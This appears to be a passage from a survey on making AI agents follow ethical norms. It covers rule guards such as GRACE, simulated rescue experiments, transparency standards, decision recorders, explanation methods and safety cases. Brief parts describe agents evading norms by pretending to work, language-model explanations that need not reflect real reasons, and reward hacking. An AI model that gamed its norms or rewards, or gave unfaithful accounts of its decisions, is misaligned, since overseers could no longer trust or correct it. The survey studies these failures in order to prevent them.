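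Alcaraz doubts that writing exceptions more carefully would be enough, because programmers have repeatedly overlooked basic flaws, such as calculations that produce numbers too large to store. The thesis instead proposes several ways to discourage norm avoidance during training and compares them on small MDPs.

These test cases differ in whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, and in whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying. In some, a second goal requires the agent to pass through the state that cancels the norm. For example, a taxi that goes into service to collect a passenger gains permission to stop on the road as a side effect of doing its job. A method that penalised every cancellation of a norm would penalise that taxi as well as the one that was only pretending to work.

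## The GRACE architecture and its separate module for moral reasons

Neufeld's supervisor and Alcaraz's judge both need people to supply the norms before the agent starts work. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a few rules and adding more when a person objects to something the agent did. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, is a rule layer that can surround almost any agent, including a language model or an RL policy. It keeps the moral reasoning in a separate component that people can read.

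### The flattening problem

Jahn and colleagues justify this separation with an argument about what they call the flattening problem:

1. An agent faces several kinds of "ought". Some come from its task, others from morality or law, and no single procedure can easily combine them.
2. Most current designs nevertheless compress them all into one policy.
3. If the policy is a neural network, people can't see which considerations led to a decision. They also have no norm to point to when they object, and a verifier has to check the whole policy at once.
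4. Designers should therefore divide the decision among several components and give the norms one of their own.

The hospital delivery robot has this problem on a small scale, since no nurse can read or challenge how its finished policy trades off patients against time. Jahn and colleagues add that norms left implicit in a policy tend to fail in new situations.

Philosophers dispute the first premise, and Jahn and colleagues cite an article titled *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name is False*. But the argument hardly needs that premise, because even if one number could correctly combine every kind of "ought", a hospital would still want to know how the robot had arrived at it. The third premise is too strong about verification, since model checkers can verify whole policies if the policy and its world are small enough. The conclusion also assumes that norms and goals can be cleanly separated,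 which experiments can test.

### Three modules

GRACE distinguishes single actions, such as dialling a number, from action types, such as "report a risk of harm". Moral reasons usually concern types. The distinction matters for a language model because it can produce far more replies than anyone could list and check in advance, whereas Pac-Man has at most five moves.

The Moral Module picks out the morally relevant facts from the agent's observations and works out which action types are permitted. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which proposes the action that best serves its task within those types. The Guard checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permitted type. If it doesn't, the Guard blocks it and requests another or suggests one itself.

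The Moral Module contains a "reason theory", a set of rules that link facts to action types, with priorities between some of the rules. It uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which a rule can defeat a weaker one, as in Neufeld's supervisor. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the agent may accept either, so there can be more than one defensible way to act.

### From a patient's message to a phone call

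The paper's example is an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. Jahn and colleagues stress that they are not endorsing hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with two rules:

1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This rule takes priority over rule 1.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The only fact that matters under the Moral Module's rules is that the message reveals the patient's location, which is private, so the only type of action it permits is protecting the location. The assistant can't send help without disclosing the location, so it does nothing, and the Guard confirms that doing nothing discloses nothing. The patient remains in danger even though all three modules have worked as designed.

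A moral advisor now steps in. This could be a clinician, a committee or another source of authority. The advisor's feedback says that doing nothing was not permissible because harm was foreseeable, and that the assistant should have reported the risk. The Moral Module checks whether reporting was among the permitted types. If it had been, the fault would lie with one of the other modules. Since it wasn't, the module adds a rule:

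3. If harm is foreseeable, report it. This rule takes priority over rule 1.

The new rule outranks rule 1 because rule 1 led to the behaviour the advisor criticised. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed this way of learning, with a "moral judge" as the advisor.

Later, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply. Reporting would disclose the location, but rule 3 overrides rule 1. Reporting would also go against the patient's wish, and neither rule 2 nor rule 3 has priority over the other, because the advisor has never commented on such a case. The Moral Module therefore permits two action types, reporting the risk and respecting the wish.

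The Decision-Making Module makes the choice and may consider how serious the danger seems or whether help would arrive in time. In the example, it proposes a phone call to report the risk. The Guard checks the call and would reject it if, for instance, the number didn't belong to an emergency service.

The rules therefore leave the hardest question in the example to the language model, and the Guard would also have allowed the opposite decision. Someone reading the rules can at least see this gap before the assistant is used with patients, and one more correction from the advisor would close it.

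### What a verifier could prove

The Moral Module's reasoning is suitable for formal proof because the same facts and rules always lead to the same permitted types. In this example, the rules depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether the message contains a private location, whether the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, and whether harm is foreseeable. That makes eight combinations, few enough to work through by hand with Horty's definitions. Reporting is permitted in all four combinations where harm is foreseeable, but it is the only permitted type in just the two without the patient's request. If a hospital wanted every such risk reported, this check would show that the rules don't ensure it.

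The same exercise shows a less obvious fault. When all three rules apply, rule 3 overrides confidentiality even if the assistant then respects the patient's wish and reports nothing, so protecting the location is no longer on the list of permitted action types. Because the Guard only requires an action to match one type on the list, an assistant could leave the patient alone, send the location to an insurer and pass the check. A proof that the Guard followed its definition would not reveal this fault, because it is in the definition.

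Clinicians could also give contradictory advice. One might criticise the assistant for keeping a location secret, and another for revealing one in a similar case. The learning algorithm in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, adds priorities without removing old ones, so Rules 1 and 3 would each outrank the other. Under Horty's definitions, each would then defeat the other, and the assistant would have neither duty. Software could easily detect such a loop, but the clinicians would still have to settle their disagreement.

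Like the earlier proofs about robots, these checks assume that the facts they are given are correct. Those facts can be uncertain, since a patient who writes about self-harm may be describing a plan, a memory or a song. Jahn and colleagues allow neural networks to help interpret such observations.

A similar difficulty arises when the Guard must decide whether a concrete action is an instance of a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues say that this check may be easy and exact in some applications but "probabilistic at best" in others. For example, a phone number can be compared exactly with a list of emergency numbers, but it is much harder to decide whether a reply gives away somebody's location, since the reply might do so indirectly by mentioning only the café opposite the park.

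For checks of this second kind, a hospital could test the Guard on sample replies. If the Guard caught all 3,000 replies that disclosed private information, its true miss rate on similar replies could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

The Guard also enforces prohibitions more easily than duties to act. It can stop a message that reveals a location when the assistant tries to send it. But if the duty is to report a risk "eventually", no finite delay violates it. The thesis illustrates this distinction with a person who has fallen into water but isn't drowning, whom the agent must rescue at some point. With a deadline, such as two minutes, the Guard could check whether the agent had acted in time.

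Jahn and colleagues say the design supports formal verification and statistical guarantees, but present neither for the therapy assistant. They leave two necessary steps to future work: expressing the action types in temporal logic and generating the Guard's checks automatically from them.

### Rescues on a simulated bridge

The GRACE paper cites two proof-of-concept implementations by Dargasz, one for RL agents and one for language models. It gives no design or results for the language-model version, so the therapy example only illustrates how the reasoning should work. The evidence about behaviour comes from the RL version, which Dargasz describes in her thesis.

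In most of the tests, an agent delivers a package on a grid of 49 squares. It has to cross a bridge that a pedestrian also uses, and a collision may knock the pedestrian into the water. Another person walks along the shore and sometimes falls in. The simulator signals to the agent whether anyone is on the bridge and whether anyone is in the water, so the experiment doesn't test perception.

Dargasz trained three neural networks separately. One delivers the package and one rescues people. The third estimates which action would push somebody off the bridge, and a shield blocks actions that this network rates above 0.8. If the agent has a duty to rescue someone, the rescue network takes control. If its only duty is to avoid pushing people, the delivery network stays in control and the shield restricts its actions.

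The agent began with no moral rules. For 100 episodes, a program with fixed rules stood in for the human advisor, and the agent learned from its feedback to rescue people, not to push them, and to put rescue first when the two duties conflicted. In the next 1,000 episodes, the agent delivered every package and made 631 rescues in the 631 episodes when somebody was in the water. It also pushed 44 people off the bridge. These pushes matched the 44 cases in which it detected a conflict between its duties, so they followed from the priority it had learned.

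Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by Rodriguez-Soto's method, which combines task and ethical rewards in a single score. The second agent made 874 rescues in 874 episodes and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the pedestrian to move and still reach the person in the water. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait.

Dargasz argues that the second agent overfitted to this simulation, because a real robot wouldn't know how long somebody could stay afloat. The concern is reasonable, but the reason-based agent harmed people in a simulation where it could have saved everyone. Its rules don't take probabilities into account. In another test, each trial started with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the pedestrian in. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning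 at each time step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 trials and pushed 456 people. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it made only 413 rescues but still pushed 450 people. Dargasz acknowledges that such a change might justify a different priority.

### When the reasoning is right and the action is wrong

In other tests, the agent and its simulated advisor had the same rules but applied "do not push" and "rescue" to different actions. The advisor counted stepping onto the bridge while anyone was there as a violation, but the network had learned only to avoid pushing people, because its training penalised nothing else. The advisor also expected the agent to rescue whoever fell in first, while the rescue network sent it to the nearest person.

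The thesis defines the right action for a rescue as whichever action the rescue network selects. This simplifies the logic, and Dargasz proves that such an action is compatible with every other duty the agent has accepted at that moment. But it also means that the agent complies by definition, however badly the network performs. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent still reasoned correctly but often went to the old spot, and it made 99 rescues in 396 episodes.

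The clearest failure occurred on a map with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person. Dargasz trained the agent with the person on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. Each row below covers 1,000 episodes on the changed map.

| Networks retrained after the change | Deliveries | People pushed | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 438 | 0 |
| The network that predicts pushes | 586 | 0 | 0 |
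| That network and the delivery network | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent had the correct rule and detected no conflict with another duty, yet it pushed 438 people because the network failed to recognise the danger. An inspector who read only the agent's moral reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

The second row shows that people can edit norms separately from goals but may have to retrain the rest of the agent afterwards. The improved shield prevented the pushes, but the delivery network kept trying to use the bridge, which was now forbidden. Dargasz had seen the same problem earlier, when an agent trained without the shield made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes after she switched the shield on. Vegan Pac-Man also got stuck when its rules forbade the power pellets.

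Separate networks still have a practical advantage. After the danger spot moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, whereas Rodriguez-Soto's method needed a new ethical weight and a completely new agent. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, calculating that weight exceeded a two-hour limit. The reason-based agent delivered every package on that map and earned 568 rescue rewards in 577 episodes with somebody in the water.

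All these results come from small simulations with a programmed advisor. Jahn and colleagues plan to study advice from real people, and to measure how much moral guidance slows an agent down and how reliably the agent follows the norms.

### Dispositions instead of rules

A different objection is that a good agent shouldn't need a guard to stop it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules written in advance work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations, and that agents can follow them without forming lasting habits. They also criticise designs with a single reward for hiding moral trade-offs and encouraging agents to exploit the reward. They would rather train an agent to have dispositions such as honesty and fairness, which should persist when its incentives, partners or surroundings change.

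This criticism applies only partly to GRACE, because one rule can override another and an advisor can add new ones. But the agent inside doesn't have to acquire any moral habits. When the shield failed on the changed bridge map, nothing restrained the delivery network, because the network was rewarded only for deliveries.

One technique that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend is affinity-based RL, which other researchers developed. Designers write down a "virtue prior", a simple policy that represents good conduct, and train the agent to maximise

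expected reward − λ × distance from the prior

where the distance is the mean squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities and λ sets how much it counts. In a simulated game inspired by *Papers, Please*, a higher λ made the agent choose the honest action more often.

In the delivery robot example, with a penalty of 25 points for each blocked patient, the ordinary robot scores best by always taking the long route as long as the penalty per minute is below 1.125 points. If the hospital raised the penalty per minute to 1.2 points and training continued, the robot would learn to take the short route every time. If the prior always takes the long route and λ is 1, the best policy at 1.2 points instead takes the short route on only 7.5% of trips. It keeps the average chance of blocking a patient within 5% until the penalty per minute reaches about 1.57 points. At 2 points,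 it takes the short route on 87.5% of trips.

In a case this simple, a verifier could therefore prove the range of incentives over which the robot is disposed to keep its duty. For a larger agent, testers could change the incentives or the other agents it deals with and measure how often its conduct changes. Ghasemi and Crowley propose such tests but report no experiments of their own.

Both methods need someone to specify which actions count as virtuous. In the game, the designers had labelled one action as honest. A therapy assistant can be honest or dishonest in many ways, so testers would have to judge individual replies, as GRACE's Guard does. A patient would also have no rule to challenge, only a prior and a record of past behaviour.

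Ghasemi and Crowley propose an architecture that combines dispositions with hard constraints. It first applies a "deontic guard", a filter that enforces constraints the agent must never break, and only then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that aims for the best outcomes. They recommend formal methods for the constraints. A verifier could check the filter against a written specification, while the evidence for the agent's virtues would come mostly from tests.

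## Explaining and recording a robot's decisions

Tests show how a robot usually behaves, but after an accident people want to know about a particular decision. Suppose the hospital delivery robot blocks a stretcher and a patient reaches surgery late. A nurse wants to know whether it will happen again, an investigator wants the sequence of events, and a lawyer wants to know whether the manufacturer had considered the risk. A single explanation is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

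The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed this problem in March 2022 with IEEE 7001, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) had described the draft standard eight months earlier, and the final wording may differ from the paper's.

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. It names five kinds of recipient: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Europe's aviation regulator also distinguishes between audiences, and European law gives some people a right to an explanation.

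### Rating a robot's transparency

Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). An assessor checks whether the robot or its documentation has the feature a level requires. The table shows the draft's levels for two of the groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
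| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if …?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
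| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

Winfield and colleagues rate a fictional teddy bear called RoboTED, which recognises faces through cameras in its eyes and talks to children using an online chatbot. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an interactive guide, and level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, who can see how the manufacturer validated it, for investigators, who have a log, and for lawyers, who can consult an ethical risk assessment. The original design had no log, and the rating assumes that the manufacturer added one after the risk assessment recommended it.

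The risk assessment also warned that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them. The manual explains this danger to parents. But if the bear told a child to keep a secret, a level 2 log would probably show only what it said. Nobody could tell from the log why the bear said it, because decisions appear only at level 3 and reasons at level 4.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with an adequate manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to report the level for every group, and to choose them according to the harm the system could do. In their second example, a company planning a hospital cleaning robot considers level 3 enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot with a learned policy would need level 4 or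 5.

The higher levels are also hardest to reach with learned policies. In 2021, answering "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to inspect every part of a neural network without understanding its behaviour. The definition requires honesty, so a robot that gave false answers wouldn't comply, but an assessor might have no easy way to detect them.

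### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, the box should also record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

A decision recorder would work well for a robot that reasons with explicit rules. A learned policy has no governor to check its actions against such rules unless somebody adds one. The recorder could store the network's inputs, its chosen action and the version of its weights. Engineers could then rerun the network and reproduce the decision, but they still would not know which features of the scene affected it.

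Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for the recorder. It can log:

- motor commands and the positions the motors actually reached
- readings from touch, infrared and other sensors
- sound clips and camera frames
- text commands and replies
- battery level and network status
- a code for each decision, with the reason for it.

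Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Apart from housekeeping data such as the time and a checksum, every field in these operational records is optional, including the one for decisions and reasons. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard without logging any decisions.

The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full. This works well for collisions, which people notice at once, but less well for slower harms, such as a patient's growing dependence on a robot, because the early evidence may be overwritten before anyone looks for it.

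### Two investigations, one on paper and one enacted

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an imaginary case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to call for help. The paper uses why-because analysis, in which investigators test each supposed cause by asking whether the outcome would still have occurred without it. For example, Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because it sent its signal through the same home hub that the robot had lost contact with.

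The imaginary log shows that the robot had detected the lost connection and asked for help out loud, probably in terms that Rose didn't understand. Its sensors were also faulty, almost certainly because a cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend a backup connection that alerts an engineer instead of Rose. The case illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the researchers invented both the accident and the evidence.

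*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a better test, held in February 2024 at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The researchers staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton for lifting boxes. Two investigators who had not seen the accident interviewed everyone involved and examined the recorder's data.

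In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul later goes back to work alone, against advice. A box falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands.

The recorder logged 12 values once a second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. An unplanned fault stopped it from capturing any muscle data. The elbow readings showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators had low confidence in this without the muscle data. One reading a second is also slow for judging a push, which can take less than a second.

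The investigators were highly confident that the robot had lost all power in the second accident, because every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as the staging team had planned a power cut. But the debriefing revealed that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder itself had failed, so the log supported their conclusion less firmly than they had thought. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working.

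The investigators also struggled to interpret the data and asked for a tool to plot it or play it back, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They wished they had looked at the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

This is useful evidence that a recorder can settle some factual disputes. But it comes from a single staged event, and the exoskeleton made no ethical decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether investigators could reconstruct one.

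### Explaining why a shield blocked an action

A log of a learned policy would be more useful if it also contained reasons. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generate reasons for one part of the system, the shield, but don't try to explain the system's neural network.

Their method starts from the same model and specification as the shield. For each state s and action a, software calculates the risk of a violation within the next h steps:

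risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the risk from there if the agent acts as safely as possible. The sum covers every possible next state. An action is safe if its risk is at or below a limit the user chooses.

The software then sorts the states into four categories. In a safe state every action is safe, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state no action is safe but nothing has gone wrong yet, and in an unsafe state the violation has already happened. With a 5% limit, the delivery robot's choice between its two routes is critical, because only the long route is safe. If the long route closes and leaves only the short one, the state becomes dangerous, and the shield permits the short route as the least risky action available.

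People get the explanation in three stages:

1. A decision tree shows why the present state belongs to its category. For the delivery robot, it might ask whether both routes are open.
2. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in states of this kind. Here it would allow only the long route.
3. A third tree shows what could happen after a blocked action. It lists the most likely sequences of events that end in a violation, until their combined probability exceeds the limit.

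The third tree assumes that the agent takes the safest action at every later step. In a game where an agent crosses slippery ice, one such tree showed an 8% chance of falling into a hole after a step north, just above the limit of 7.5%. The step would therefore have been unacceptable even if the agent had acted as safely as possible afterwards.

Rieder and colleagues judge the explanations by their size. The table compares the size of the shield's original lookup table with the number of nodes in a single tree for the whole shield and in the trees for the first two stages.

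| Task | Size of lookup table | Single tree | First tree | Second tree, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-lane highway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane highway, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three-lane highway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

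For the three-lane road with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures of just under 70 nodes for the first tree and 36 for the second. Computing a shield took at most 50 seconds on a laptop, and the slowest tree took 17.4 seconds.

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree, whether or not the explanation is split in two. In three of the six tasks, the first-stage tree and an average second-stage tree together have more nodes than the single tree. Splitting the explanation makes a large difference on the two variable-speed highways, where a single tree is too big to understand. Some second-stage trees are also much larger than average. One on the two-lane road with variable speed had 81 nodes.

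The first tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield's risk analysis does, but the model itself can be wrong. On the three-lane road with variable speed, the agent crashed a few times in training even with the shield on, because the model didn't match the simulator perfectly. In such a case, the trees could label an action safe just before it caused a crash.

Rieder and colleagues did not test the trees on people, though they say a user study would be of interest. A small tree is probably easier to read than a large one, but a nurse who reads it may still not understand it or get better at predicting the robot's behaviour. The trees were small partly because the researchers supplied helpful concepts, such as the distance to the nearest hole. A hospital would have to supply concepts like "the patient's privacy is at risk", which are much harder to compute.

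The trees also can't explain a choice between two actions that the shield allows. If both routes had a risk below 5%, the trees would show that either was acceptable, but not why the robot's network selected one over the other.

### Explaining the policy itself

Other methods try to explain that remaining choice. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the policy computed, and each of the common methods can fail to produce a faithful explanation in a different way.

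Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on a decision. A simple version removes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the delivery robot stops if either its camera or its tag reader detects a stretcher, and both detect one. Removing either signal alone changes nothing, because the other still makes the robot stop. Both inputs therefore score zero, although together they fully account for the decision. Removing inputs in groups would fix this, but each extra input doubles the number of groups. Camera images have too many pixels to test every group, so these methods have to approximate.

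A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action, such as "the robot would have kept going if the stretcher had been three metres away instead of two". It is the easiest of these explanations to check, because engineers can run the network on the altered input. But one decision can have many true counterfactuals. The robot might also have kept going if the patient had been younger, and a manufacturer could choose to report only the counterfactual about distance.

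Policy summaries show people a selection of situations and what the agent does in them. Some methods select the situations where the choice of action has the greatest effect on future reward. If a robot's reward does not account for privacy, announcing a diagnosis in front of visitors does not lower that reward, so the method would not count the situation as important. An accurate summary could therefore omit the policy's most serious ethical fault.

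A decision tree that imitates the network can also mislead. The Pong tree that Bastani's team extracted had a fault that the network didn't have, so an explanation based on the tree would have been wrong about the network in the situations where the tree lost.

An agent built on a language model can explain its actions, but its explanations are weak evidence of its reasons, because the model generates them like any other text and nothing guarantees that they match what produced the action. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from a person but would be less ready to accept it from a machine. An investigator can still use a stated reason as a lead and test it by changing something it doesn't mention. If a therapy assistant says that it reported a risk because the patient mentioned self-harm, the investigator could send the same message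 from a patient of a different age. If the assistant doesn't report the risk this time, its stated reason was at best incomplete. People may also trust a system too much because it explains itself, and Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools had this effect.

### Why a reward is a poor reason

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not justify anything. Knoks and Slavkovik's remark that an agent trained on human feedback can say only that "it maximized the reward" is brief, but the rest of their paper gives it support. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what words like "right" and "reason" have in common across morality, law and self-interest. It separates four kinds of judgment:

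- *Right* and *wrong* apply to actions and don't come in degrees.
- *Good* and *bad* do come in degrees, and something can be neither.
- *Fitting* applies to a person's response, including what prompted it. Somebody who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly. Somebody who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not.
- A *reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action. One reason can outweigh another.

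It is easy to identify good and right actions in a reinforcement learning agent. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that an action is good if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. An action can therefore be bad in itself but right overall, like an unpleasant step towards a better result. For these to be moral judgments, the agent needs a separate moral reward, so that what is good for its task doesn't count as morally good.

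Reasons are harder to find because there are usually several for and against an action, but the agent receives only one number for it. Moral reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and can't always be added up.

The delivery robot's arithmetic illustrates both problems. With a penalty of 25 points for each blocked patient, "it maximized the reward" means only that the long route's score of −2.25 is higher than the short route's −2.5. An engineer who kept the two parts of the reward separate could give a reason for each route: the risk to patients favours the long one by 2.25 points, and the travel time favours the short one by 2. These reasons still don't explain why blocking a patient is as bad as 25 minutes of delay.

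The objection is therefore strongest for agents with a single combined reward. If an agent has several moral rewards, as in the later work of Rodriguez-Soto's group, its designers could at least report which reward determined the agent's choice.

Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish two questions that an explanation might answer. The first is why an action was right overall, which can be answered by citing reasons, such as the danger to patients. The second is why those facts count as reasons, which takes a moral theory to answer. People with different theories can agree on the first answer, so a hospital robot has to give its reasons but doesn't need a moral theory to justify them. The people who wrote its specification have to do that.

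Fittingness matters to investigators because a robot can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose it takes the long route on two days, once because of the risk to patients and once because an error in its map made the short route look blocked. The action is right both times, but only the first is a fitting response. A log of the robot's movements would look the same on both days, yet if it was responding only to the map error, it might take the short route despite the risk once somebody corrected the map.

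### What an explanation of an ethical decision needs

Taken together, these points suggest that an explanation should contain five things:

1. The facts the robot relied on, and how certain it was of them.
2. The actions it considered, and what it expected each to lead to.
3. The reasons for and against each action, including those that lost.
4. The rule or ranking that settled the matter, and who chose it.
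5. Evidence that these reasons actually produced the action.

The explanation should include the reasons that were outweighed, because they still matter after the decision. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a person who breaks a promise in order to save a drowning child is right to do so, but may still need to apologise. Similarly, if the delivery robot takes the long route to protect patients, the ward may still need a warning that the dose will be late.

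A full explanation of the delivery robot's choice might be that both routes were open and the short one would have saved two minutes, but the hospital's 5% limit on the chance of blocking a patient ruled it out. The explanation would also include the estimated chances, 10% for the short route and 1% for the long one. Engineers could then raise the limit to 15% in a simulation and check that the robot's choice changed.

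The 2019 robot that followed Asimov's laws could provide most of this, because it compared tasks law by law and logged its reasoning. A shielded policy can provide it for blocked actions, since the calculated risk is the actual reason the shield blocks them. When the shield allows several actions, the neural network outputs one and perhaps some estimated values, but no reasons or ranking. A hospital could reduce this problem by adding rules until the choices left to the network have little ethical importance, such as which of two empty corridors to use.

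## Building a safety argument for a learned component

Proofs, test results and explanations each cover part of a system's behaviour, so a hospital considering a delivery robot has to judge whether together they are enough to justify using it. An assurance case sets out that judgment as an argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this hospital", and splits it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with a test, a proof or a record. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases, the most common kind of assurance case, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Such cases now often inform approval decisions in aviation, defence and healthcare.

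Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram shows each claim, its context, the evidence for it, and the strategy, which is the reason the smaller claims support the larger one. If the strategy is to argue that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, a reviewer can ask who looked for the hazards and what they might have missed. The conclusion is always provisional, because a new hazard can overturn it even if every test result was correct.

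### From a hazard to a trained vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Europe's aviation regulator proposes a comparable process called learning assurance.

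Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

| Stage | Evidence | Main change for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the safety requirements on the component | None |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | They apply to whole sequences of actions |
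| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification, and plans for training, testing and verification | The plans replace fixed datasets |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design choices, and the developers' test results | The log must include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests must look beyond the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of errors | The log must record sequences of states |

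Imrie and colleagues work through the stages with a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has 48 range sensors and enough energy for 250 time steps. Its surroundings contain eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods, and one obstacle, all in random positions.

In the first stage, a hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones would put the goods at substantial risk. A collision would also endanger the staff who had to retrieve the damaged vehicle. The team set three requirements:

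1. The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. It hits the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

AMLAS assumes that such requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. Even with a flawless argument for the first requirement, the vehicle could therefore still fail on four missions in ten.

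In the second stage, engineers working on an object detector would translate the requirements into acceptable rates of missed and false detections. The RL policy steers the whole vehicle, and a single steering action is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, so the team kept the three requirements unchanged. The team warned the developers that the second and third requirements could conflict with the aim of reaching the destination.

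The third stage changes most. AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but an RL agent generates its own data by acting. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply these four requirements to the simulator and the training plan. For example, the simulator must reproduce the real physics and cover the real operating conditions, and the agent must explore enough of those conditions. Their example vehicle exists only in simulation, so they did not have to show that the simulator matches the world, which is the hardest part of this stage. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

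In the fourth stage, the developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its destination and penalised it 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They trained a neural network and tested it in 1,000 random missions. A separate verification team then ran 500 random missions and 250 that started within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. The team also used the model checker PRISM on a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour.

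| | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally met its requirements but broke the first two when it started near the obstacle. They advise returning to the third stage, so they describe the sixth without carrying it out. In the sixth stage, the team would test the vehicle as part of the whole delivery job and look for reward hacking. For example, a vehicle that had learned to drive everywhere in reverse might collect its full reward but damage the goods.

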